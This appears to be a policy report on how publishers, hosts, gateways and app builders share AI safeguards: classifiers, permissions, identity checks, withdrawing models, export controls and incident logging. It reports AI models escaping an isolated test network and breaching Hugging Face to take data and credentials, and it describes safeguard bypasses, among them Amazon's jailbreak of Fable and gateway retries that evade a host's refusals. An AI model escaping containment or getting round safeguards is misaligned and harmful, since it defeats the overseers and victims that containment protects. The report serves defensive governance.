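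### When the publisher ships a classifier separately

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot run a filter on other people's machines, but it can publish a classifier for them to run. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models trained to label text according to a written policy. OpenAI tested it internally on applying several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. It outperformed the ordinary gpt-oss models and GPT-5 with reasoning on.

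Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can leave such a tool off. The UK AI Security Institute agrees, but still thinks the tool is worthwhile because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled misuse and gives app builders a ready-made part for their products. Both points are right, and the difference between them matters when reading a publisher's safety claims.

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 80 of every 100 harmful requests, and the publisher's classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers to the rest. With both in place, 2 harmful answers reach the user for every 100 harmful requests. A host that runs only the model lets through 20. If a modifier's further training cuts refusals from 80 to 40 and the classifier still catches 90%, then 6 harmful answers get through with the classifier and 60 without it.

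| Harmful answers per 100 harmful requests | Host runs the classifier | Host leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 20 |
| Weights trained further | 6 | 60 |

If the publisher tested the model and classifier together and reported 2%, that figure understates the rate tenfold for the host that left the classifier off. The second row shows why it is useful to distinguish safeguards inside the model from those outside it. Further training tripled the harm at a host that kept the classifier on, but the harm was still less than from the original model with no classifier. Ansari's ratings obscure this a little, because they count output filtering as inadequate against anyone who trains a model further with moderate skill. Ansari explains that the score deliberately gives no credit for filters outside the model, which may well survive further training.

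Nobody is clearly responsible for running the classifier unless a contract assigns the job. The host can run it for everyone, but it pays for the extra computing and competes with hosts that don't. The app builder can run it only for its own product. A gateway adds to the problem because it may send one message to a host that runs the classifier and the next to a host that doesn't. If half the harmful requests in the example went to each host, 11 in 100 would succeed with the original weights. The app builder would not know which host to complain to.

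A publisher should report its results with and without the classifier, and a host should state in its model listing whether the classifier is on. App builders that use a gateway can then exclude hosts that don't run the classifier, or run it themselves.

### Whether hosts serve the same model

Even without a classifier, the same weights can behave differently on different hosts, because hosts use different software, settings and precision. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts on a Chinese routing service in the last quarter of 2025. They argue that customers buy a service rather than a model, and that the service's speed, limits and error messages depend on the host. They did not measure safeguards, and they work for the company that runs the routing service, which benefits if customers think hosts differ.

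The same model's accuracy can vary widely between hosts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in August 2025 that one open-weight model's score on a benchmark ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% depending on the host. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b and found a much smaller spread, of 9.5 points on a mathematics contest and 4.8 on a general measure of quality. The two comparisons may not cover the same hosts or settings, so the smaller spread doesn't show that hosts improved.

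Customers often cannot see the cause. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government site where people compare chatbots, reports trying to use full-precision versions of open models. It warns that some hosts, notably those the site reached through OpenRouter, may serve less precise versions without saying so.

*DiFR* (2025) checks a host by comparing the words its model produces with those that a trusted copy of the same weights would have chosen. It tested about 500,000 tokens from each of several public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the scores varied substantially. A high score suggests that the host is running something other than the reference set-up, which is not necessarily worse. Moonshot AI, the Chinese publisher of the Kimi models, wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users had complained about odd benchmark scores, and that hosts using the wrong settings had caused many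 of these cases. It found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts, and released a set of tests that takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. It also promised to give hosts early access to new models and to publish a ranking of their test results.

Kimi's tests cover accuracy, image reading and tool calls, but not whether a host's copy still refuses what Moonshot trained it to refuse. The nearest evidence comes from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which ran identical weights in six serving programs, including llama.cpp, and tried a standard set of attempts to get harmful answers. The success rate against a small DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points depending on the program, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently.

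That experiment ran on the researchers' own machines, so it shows the effect of software alone and leaves out everything else a commercial host might change. The software mattered less than the model. With one of the programs, about 52% of the attempts succeeded against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama. An app builder worried about harmful answers should therefore spend more effort on choosing the model than on choosing the host's software, but should still test the service it will actually use. Publishers can help with that testing. Moonshot, for example, could expand the tests that hosts already run to include a few dozen requests that its models should refuse.

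### Instructions, limits, permissions and approval

The remaining safeguards all sit outside the weights, and most of them fall to the app builder.

System instructions are easy to lose because they take effect only if someone sends them. The compar:IA team found that closed models usually come with default instructions from their developers, while the open-weight models on its site initially ran with none. One of these, Chocolatine, needed custom instructions to perform comparably. A publisher that relies on system instructions to keep a model within bounds has to tell hosts and app builders to include them. The app builder should treat the instructions as guidance to the model and use software to block anything that must never happen.

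Rate limits apply to the account holder. Ansari's documents, from May 2026, show Anthropic allowing each organisation 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on its highest numbered tier. An organisation's users share its limit, so one user of the coding assistant could use up an allowance meant for thousands. The company selling the assistant therefore needs its own limit for each user. When requests come through a gateway, the host may be able to limit only the gateway as a whole.

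Limiting requests is also a poor way to limit their effects. The host counts one request even if the answer sets off a program that tries thousands of passwords. The app builder runs that program, so it can count the login attempts and stop the program after ten.

Whoever runs a tool should control its permissions. The companies that Ansari studied all let customers define which tools a model may call and with what inputs, and some check that each call has the right form. But the host can't tell from these controls whether a user is allowed to test a particular website. The app builder can restrict the assistant to addresses that the customer has shown it owns. The app builder also has to provide a sandbox, an isolated place for programs to run, unless the model's provider supplies one. Ansari found that OpenAI had the clearest ready-made sandbox, and that Anthropic and AWS left most of that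 work to customers. If a gateway or host runs a tool itself, as OpenRouter does with its web search, it is responsible for that tool's permissions.

OpenAI's kit for building agents includes a step that pauses for a person's approval, and Anthropic's feature for operating a computer can ask for confirmation, but the app builder still has to decide who that person is. If a coding assistant asks its user to approve a password test, the approval protects an honest user from a mistake by the model but doesn't stop a dishonest user, who will say yes. Actions that could harm outsiders need approval from someone else, such as the owner of the site being tested or a member of the app builder's staff.

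Permissions and approvals have the advantage that they don't depend on the model behaving safely. If further training removes the model's refusals, the software will still block an address that isn't on the approved list. This holds only if the software makes the check, because the model may ignore a system instruction to ask before running anything.

### Hugging Face and its breach logs

In July 2026 Hugging Face ran into a safeguard applied by a company that could not tell who was making the request. An AI agent had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems and taken some internal datasets and several credentials. To work out what the agent had done, the security team needed to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, and it wanted AI models to do most of the reading.

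According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyze the logs with leading models from commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This let the team finish in hours a job that would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model tested and ready before they need it, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

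Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking ability without the classifiers that block such behaviour on its live services, so that it could see their full strength. It relied on an isolated network to contain the models, but they escaped. A developer can always remove the safeguards that it runs itself, and the ones OpenAI removed were the kind that stopped Hugging Face from investigating.

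Many commentators took the story as evidence against safeguards on closed models. Fortune (2026) quoted David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, as saying that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". They did in this case, but removing them for everyone would also help attackers who cannot run a capable model themselves. The more useful replies were about how to tell defenders from attackers.

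OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the model could do the work, but the provider had no way to confirm that the logs came from Hugging Face's systems or that the people sending them were its security staff. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, wants customers to be able to attach proof of such facts to their requests, so that a provider can grant a narrow exception. It is promoting its own technology for this and does not claim that anyone has used it in a real breach.

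In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, said that no leading provider offered legitimate investigators a verified route around the safeguards. This seems too strong, because OpenAI already had *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which gives approved defenders fewer refusals but still forbids stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program after the attack and invited other defenders to apply. Kelley's claim is more plausible if she meant a route that a company can use on the night of a breach, since OpenAI's statement does not say how long approval takes.

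A provider can also offer something between a full answer and a refusal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model and that GPT-5.6 Sol has similar protections. An investigator would then get weaker help instead of none. Hugging Face did not name the services that refused its requests, so it is unclear whether any of them worked this way.

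If a host blocks requests that are harmful only in some contexts, it should also run an exception process, because only the host can switch off its classifier. The customer should apply before an emergency and name the staff who will use the access. Both have to plan for stolen credentials. The attacker in the Hugging Face incident had collected several, and an exception covering the company's whole account might have exempted the attacker as well as the investigators. A separate key, held outside the systems under attack and limited to the investigation, would avoid that.

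An exception to the safeguards is harder to arrange through a gateway, because loosening them on the gateway's account would loosen them for all its customers. A company that expects to need an exception should open its own account with the host and test it on an old log.

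## Identifying customers and cutting off access

A provider would have needed to identify Hugging Face's investigators before making an exception for them. A host needs much the same information to expel an abuser, who could otherwise quickly open another account.

### What each party can check

Most sellers start with the customer's payment card, which gives them a name and a billing country. The bank that issued the card has normally checked the customer's identity. This check doesn't work if the card is stolen or prepaid, and free trials often skip it.

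An identity document ties an account more firmly to a person. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued document before they could use some of its most capable models through its API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An abuser who lost each account after three days and immediately opened another would need 30 accounts in 90 days and, under OpenAI's rule, 30 people's documents. The abuser could buy or forge them, but would have to keep doing so.

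Companies can also ask what a customer wants the model for. Amazon Bedrock has first-time users of Claude models fill in a form about their company and intended use. Customers can lie, but reviewers can compare their answers with their traffic. For example, reviewers could question a customer that said it was building a recipe app but sends requests about breaking into login pages.

The app builder could run all three checks on its users, though it has a commercial reason to ask for as little information as possible at sign-up. A gateway can check the app builder. A host behind the gateway can usually check only the gateway, however thorough the host's own sign-up process is.

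Weight publishers can check people only before they download the model. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a copy on a public forum. The check depended on every approved researcher keeping the weights private, and after the leak Meta could no longer limit the model to people it had approved.

### What each party can switch off

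The table lists the main ways to cut off access. The times are counted from the decision to act, and only the time for withdrawing a closed model comes from a measured case.

| What is switched off | Who can do it | Time needed | Who loses access | What stays available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end user | App builder; gateway or host if it receives a user ID | Minutes | One person, until they sign up again | The same model in other products |
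| One API key | The app builder or the company that issued the key | Minutes | Every program using the key, including a thief's | The account's other keys |
| An app builder's account | Gateway, host or marketplace | Minutes | Every user of the product | The model from other sellers |
| A gateway's account | Host | Minutes | All the gateway's customers at that host | The model from other hosts |
| A closed model, everywhere | Its developer, with help from marketplaces and gateways | Under five hours in June 2026 | Everyone | Older models and competitors' models |
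| An open-weight model at one host | Host | Minutes | That host's customers | Other hosts and all downloaded copies |
| A repository page | Repository or publisher | Minutes | People who have not yet downloaded the model | Existing copies, copies posted elsewhere and hosts' services |
| A downloaded copy | Whoever holds it | Depends on the holder | Only the holder's users | Every other copy |

The user's employer sometimes controls access too. GitHub left Claude Fable 5 off by default for businesses using Copilot, its coding assistant, so an administrator at each company had to turn it on.

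The tradeoff in the first four rows depends on what information the companies pass along. Suppose a host serves 300,000 people through one gateway, and 20,000 of them use the coding assistant from the earlier example, including one who is guessing passwords. If the assistant and the gateway both pass on user identities, the host can block that person alone. If the assistant sends no user string, its users share one identity at the host, and blocking that identity also cuts off 19,999 innocent people. If the gateway passes on no identities, the host has to either cut off 299,999 innocent people along with the abuser or let the abuser continue.

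A host in the second position could give the app builder a deadline to find and remove the user, and cut off the whole app only if the builder misses it. The deadline should depend on the harm. A day might be reasonable for a suspicious scan of one website, but not for an attack in progress on a hospital. This works only if someone at the app builder can be reached, including at weekends.

Blocking by a host may achieve little if the gateway then sends the request to another host, as OpenRouter does when a request fails. The host should therefore mark refusals for misuse differently from ordinary failures, and the gateway should not retry the refused requests.

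### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could use Fable or Mythos. The law firm described export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

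Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy kept by the outage tracker Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply shortly before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

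AWS controlled access on Bedrock, but Anthropic made the decision. When it launched the model, AWS (2026) explained that it also offered a second route, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Anthropic could presumably close that route without anyone else's approval. Two customers with nearly identical AWS bills could therefore have different companies controlling whether they lose or regain access.

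The withdrawal also affected downstream companies. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in every version of Copilot that day. The web hosting company Vercel suspended it for all users of its gateway and told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Other Claude models kept working on both services. Willison received an error message with a suggested replacement, Claude Opus 4.8, but an app built to use only Fable would have stopped working until its builder changed it. App builders can prepare by choosing a second model and testing it with their own tools and instructions.

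The order covered only foreign nationals, but it cut off Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing or network address may show where someone lives, but not their citizenship. Checking the account holder's passport would not have been enough either, since one company account can serve thousands of employees. Their employer is most likely to know their nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* similarly advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

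Amazon helped prompt the cutoff as well as carry it out. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials about it the night before. Amazon would not discuss the details. It was an investor in Anthropic and also sold its models, so it was telling the government of a danger in a product it was still selling.

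People disagree about whether the danger justified a worldwide withdrawal. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access itself. The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

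A closed-model developer can also repair a safeguard without withdrawing the model. While Fable was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes that companies judge how serious such a bypass is before deciding how to respond. They would ask how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if weaker models could do the same work. A similar scale could also help a marketplace decide whether to warn the developer or stop selling the model immediately.

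Restoring access took far longer than cutting it off. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to reconnect the cloud marketplaces as quickly as it could, and Classmethod found Fable working on Bedrock the same day.

### Why a published model cannot be recalled

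Microsoft had much less power over WizardLM-2. A research team at the company published this family of open-weight models in April 2024, then took it down within about a day because the team had skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required. By then people had downloaded the models and were posting copies elsewhere, the technology news site 404 Media reported. The licence allowed this. OpenRouter went on offering the largest model, so customers could use it without downloading it.

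Taking the page down may still have stopped some people from finding the model, and it signaled to hosts that the publisher had doubts. Microsoft could also have asked hosts to stop serving the model. That would have affected people who lacked the hardware to run it themselves, which for a large model is most people. A publisher can't make such a request effectively without knowing which hosts offer its model, so it is best to arrange this before release.

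When someone finds a fault in an open-weight model after release, the fix reaches only the hosts and self-hosters who install it. Publishers of these models therefore have to do before release much of the testing that closed-model developers can continue afterwards.

### Resold access

Cutting off an account does little if abusers can rent someone else's. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar rather than new weaknesses.

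An illegal reseller might use stolen keys or accounts opened under false names. Either way, the model's seller has checked the identity of someone other than the person sending the requests.

Hosts may struggle to tell an illegal reseller from a legitimate gateway, because both send requests from many unrelated people through one account. Hosts can distinguish them by requiring gateways to register as such and to pass on a user identity. If an unregistered account suddenly sends legal drafts, school essays and network scans in several languages, the host should ask the account holder why.

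Gateways also have to check their own customers, because an illegal reseller can buy from a gateway as easily as from a host. A gateway helps such resellers if it accepts anyone with a card and combines their requests under its own account. Gateways can let customers limit each key to certain network addresses and a daily budget, which makes a stolen key less valuable. If a host reports abuse, the gateway should be able to trace it to one customer and end that customer's access before the host threatens to cut off all the gateway's customers.

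### The case for identity checks

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government extend this requirement to companies that rent out computing power, mainly out of concern about people training very powerful models. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude most customers. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above it and report the risky ones.

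One of their arguments is that a government cannot easily get a chip back once it has allowed it to go abroad, whereas a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend the customer at any time. That argument is at least as strong for hosted models, which a customer never possesses. The threshold is less suitable for hosted models, because a rule designed to find people training a frontier model would miss almost everyone who misuses one. Guessing passwords, for example, takes very little computing.

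In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have collected customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, among other details, and reported any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

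The rule covered companies that rent out machines on which customers run their own software. It would probably not have applied to a host that only sells answers from a ready-made model, but it would have applied to one renting machines to a foreign customer who wanted to self-host, where nobody else monitors how the model is used.

The Commerce Department never made the rule final. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind its AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, but they have not taken effect either. American hosts that check customers' identities today are mostly following their own policies or conditions set by developers. AWS (2026), for example, tells customers that Anthropic attaches access policies to its Covered Models, including Fable 5.1, wherever they are sold.

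### Verified access for security and biology

Some developers use identity checks to give selected customers access to less restricted models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, for defensive security work. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, and a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also announced a biology programme that would let vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences use a less restricted version.

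Programmes that give vetted researchers wider access make it easier to keep strict defaults, since a developer can block a risky kind of request for the public without blocking every researcher. A passport can show that an applicant is a real person, but not that they work in a laboratory with proper safety rules, so the developer also has to check the applicant's employer and purpose, and notice when they change jobs.

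Governments may take part in these decisions too. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carried a July CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. If the two people are right, a company could pass all the developer's checks and still be refused, and a developer could not promise access to anyone. Foreign defenders have particular reason to worry, because on 30 June, even with the export controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners.

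### Objections to identity checks

Privacy is the most obvious objection to identity checks. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes committed against them, and some would stop if they had to show a passport. Identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. An app builder can reduce the risk by having a specialist firm do the check and keeping only the result, but thieves can then target that firm.

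Identity checks are also harder for small companies to afford. Suppose a check costs $2 and the coding assistant has 20,000 users, most of whom pay nothing. Checking everyone would cost $40,000, which a large developer could easily afford but a small company might not have. Checking only the 200 users who want the tool for testing passwords would cost $400. A rule that requires identity checks only for risky features would be easier on small firms than one that covers every account, and it would let most users stay anonymous.

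Strict checks may also push people towards models whose users nobody can check. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Honest customers have reasons to move too. The day after Fable was withdrawn, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and marketed it as access without borders, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Z.ai must have trained the model before it knew of the withdrawal, but its marketing suited companies that had just lost a product overnight.

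The objection is strongest for skilled attackers and for models small enough to run cheaply. A model with 7 billion weights fits on an ordinary laptop, but one with a trillion takes up about 500 gigabytes, even at four bits per weight, and needs an expensive server. Anyone who wants to run the larger model without a host has to buy or rent such a server, so hosts' checks still affect many people, provided that companies renting out servers also check their customers.

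### Export controls after the weights are public

Export controls could stop access to Fable because Anthropic had kept the weights. They have much less effect on a model that anyone can download. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 followed that principle by controlling the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempting published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That is fair if the aim was to keep powerful models away from particular countries, but too harsh if it was to stop companies from sending secret weights abroad, because the exemption for published weights did not cover those. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the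 AI Diffusion Rule*.

The White House's 2026 framework also leaves out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, which the government could hardly expect Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI to do.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The division of roles in this report suggests where those chokepoints are. The Commerce Department can restrict sales of the chips that large models need, and could restrict the rental of machines that contain them, though neither measure would affect small models. The department can also restrict what American companies supply to the publisher, which may slow work on its next model but cannot withdraw a model it has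 already published.

The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List, which restricts trade with companies that the government considers a security risk. Another Lawfare article reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

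A ban on hosting would reach customers who depend on American hosts, but not those who use a foreign host or their own servers. This supports the argument in Just Security that export controls on open models would be porous. The ban would most affect law-abiding companies with little hardware, while a determined attacker would have several ways around it. The ban could still make sense if the government were worried about dependence on Chinese suppliers rather than misuse.

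The government would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Two days after Fable's withdrawal, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American host that wanted to offer it would need to know whether the rule depended on who trained the original weights or who last changed them.

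## Keeping logs and reporting incidents

A company that wants to block an abuser or repair a safeguard first has to find out what happened. Suppose a website's owner finds that someone tried 3,000 passwords on its login page between 14:02 and 14:10 one Tuesday, and traces the traffic to the coding assistant from the earlier example. The company selling the assistant has to work out who did it, what the model contributed and whether a filter failed. The gateway, the host and the website's owner each have some of the information it needs.

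### What to record

The table lists the records that investigators need and who normally has them.

| Record | Who normally holds it | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Host; the app builder may have only the name it asked for | Which model to test |
| Host that served the request | Gateway; the app builder if it buys directly | Whom to ask for the host's records |
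| System instructions | App builder | Whether the product told the model to act this way |
| Request and answer | App builder, if it saves conversations; host and gateway only where they store text | What the user asked for and what the model did |
| Tool calls and results | App builder; the owner of any outside tool | Whether the answer had any effect |
| Filter decisions | Whoever ran the filter | Whether a safeguard failed or was off |
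| End user's identity | App builder; host and gateway have at most a scrambled version | Whose access to end |
| Time | Every party, by its own clock | The order of events |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, so that investigators can see which ones contributed to an incident. It also recommends keeping outside information the model received, such as web pages. In the password case, these records could show whether the user asked for the attack or was also a victim because the model took the instruction from a web page.

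*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that a report should describe how freely the agent was acting. A user may approve each action or let the agent run unattended, and the setting can differ between tools.

Rerunning a request is a poor substitute for a saved answer because models choose their words partly at random. If a model helps with an attack one time in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten reruns will all produce refusals. Thirty reruns cut that chance to about 0.1%, but only if the investigators have the exact request, instructions and model version.

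### Joining the records

Each company keeps its own log, so investigators need a way to match entries across logs. Matching by time works badly when a host handles many requests. A host that serves 10 million requests a day handles about 116 a second. If its clock could be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the app builder's, about 460 of its requests could match a single entry in the app builder's log. Investigators can match requests by their text only if both companies kept it.

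A shared request identifier solves this. The app builder's server creates a long random number for each task and attaches it to every request, and the gateway and host log it and pass it on. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, already has such a scheme, called Trace Context, which uses one 32-character identifier for the whole task and a shorter one for each step. The step identifier matters because one user instruction may set off dozens of requests, and a gateway may retry a failed request at another host.

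Many hosts and gateways return their own identifier with each answer. These identifiers also work if each company stores its neighbour's next to its own, though the app builder then depends on the gateway to look up the host's. Whichever method the companies choose, the identifier should reveal nothing about the user, and the app builder should create a new one for each task. Otherwise a host could use it to follow one person across conversations.

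With these records, the app builder could solve the password case quickly. It searches its tool logs for the website's address and finds a program that one user's session started at 14:02, and the identifier of the request behind it. The gateway looks up the identifier and names the host. The host reports the model version and what its classifier decided. The website owner's logs confirm how many attempts arrived. These logs help because, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out, the company running an agent and the company providing a tool see different parts of what happened.

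### Where reconstruction fails

The same investigation could go wrong if the gateway switched hosts partway through. Suppose the first host's classifier refused the user's sixth request, the gateway treated the refusal as an ordinary failure, and a second host answered. The second host would see one odd request and no earlier warning. Only the gateway can show that another host had already refused, and to do so it must log every attempt and the reason for each failure. If it logs only the successful attempt, the investigators will blame the second host's filter and miss the fault in the gateway's retry rule.

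If the host doesn't store the text, the app builder may have the only copy, and the host can't tell whether the app builder has edited it. To detect edits, the host can keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text with a secret key. When the app builder hands over the text, the host computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match. This works only if someone kept the text, because it can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

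An app builder can protect its own log in a similar way, by adding to each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry must then rewrite all the later ones to hide it, and the app builder can expose even that if it regularly sends its latest fingerprint to another company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* identifies storing less data while keeping logs hard to alter as a problem that still needs research.

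A missing version number can mislead the publisher as well as the app builder. Suppose the host replaced the model at noon on the day of the attack, and the app's log records only a name such as "coder-latest". The publisher might test the new version, see it refuse and close the report, while the old version keeps running at other hosts. For an open-weight model, the host should also disclose a fingerprint of the weight files, since two hosts may use the same name for copies that differ in precision or further training.

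### Telling the host and the publisher

An app builder that finds an abusive user can close the account and warn the host, which may be serving the same person through other products. The company running a filter needs examples of what the filter missed.

An app builder can check whether a fault comes from the model or the host by sending the same request many times to a second host that runs the same weights. If both hosts fail at a similar rate, the weights are probably the cause, and the publisher should be told. If only one fails, the cause is more likely to be that host's settings or software. An app builder that uses a gateway may have no contact at the host, so the gateway should forward the report and return the reply. The report should include the request identifiers, times, version and harm, and whether any misuse is continuing, but it rarely needs the user's name.

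Some publishers have promised to make such reports easier. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, signatories with the most powerful models promise to tell app builders, modifiers and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. They also promise to look for incidents themselves, for example in media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

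An app builder may still keep quiet for fear of seeming to admit fault. The European Commission tried to remove this fear for model developers that report to regulators by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An app builder would need a similar promise from its host.

### Warning everyone who uses a model

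A closed-model developer can fix a fault on its own servers, so customers often don't need to do anything. If they do, the developer can notify its direct customers and ask marketplaces and gateways to notify theirs. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, AWS, GitHub and Vercel each told their own customers.

The publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know who is running it. OpenAI, for example, can't write to everyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-120b, and the download count doesn't show whether a copy serves thousands of apps or none. But commercial hosts advertise their models, so OpenAI could send a warning to those that offer this one and to the main gateways, and ask them to pass it on. Many app builders would then receive the warning without OpenAI learning their names. Self-hosters would have to notice it on the repository page or in the news.

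A publisher warning people about a faulty model can easily miss modified copies. Someone who trains the model further and publishes the result under a new name may not follow the original publisher's notices, and the hosts that serve the new version may not either. Hugging Face shows when an uploader has declared that a model is derived from another, so the publisher can find at least some of these copies. The warning should identify the faulty weights by fingerprint as well as by name.

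A detailed warning can also help attackers. If it explains how to get past a model's refusals, people with their own copies of the model can use the method indefinitely. The publisher can first send the details to hosts it knows, give them a few days to install a filter, and then publish a general notice. It can use the same list of hosts that it needs for withdrawing a model, if the list includes an emergency contact at each.

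### Legal deadlines

Until recently, few laws required anyone to report an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own. The table lists the main EU and American reporting deadlines, and its last column shows whether the responsible party is likely to have the records it needs.

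| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Date of effect | Has the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider of the system, often the app builder | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below | Partly: needs the host's version and filter records |
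| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's developer or publisher | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | **Often not, if the model is open-weight** |
| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that signed | The model's developer or publisher | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Sets out how signatories meet Article 55 | **Often not, if the model is open-weight** |
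| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 1 January 2026 | **Often not, if the model is open-weight** |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | **Often not, if the model is open-weight** |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent material | Online service providers, probably including many hosts and app builders | As soon as reasonably possible | In force | Yes, for what it has found |

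Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and complete it later.

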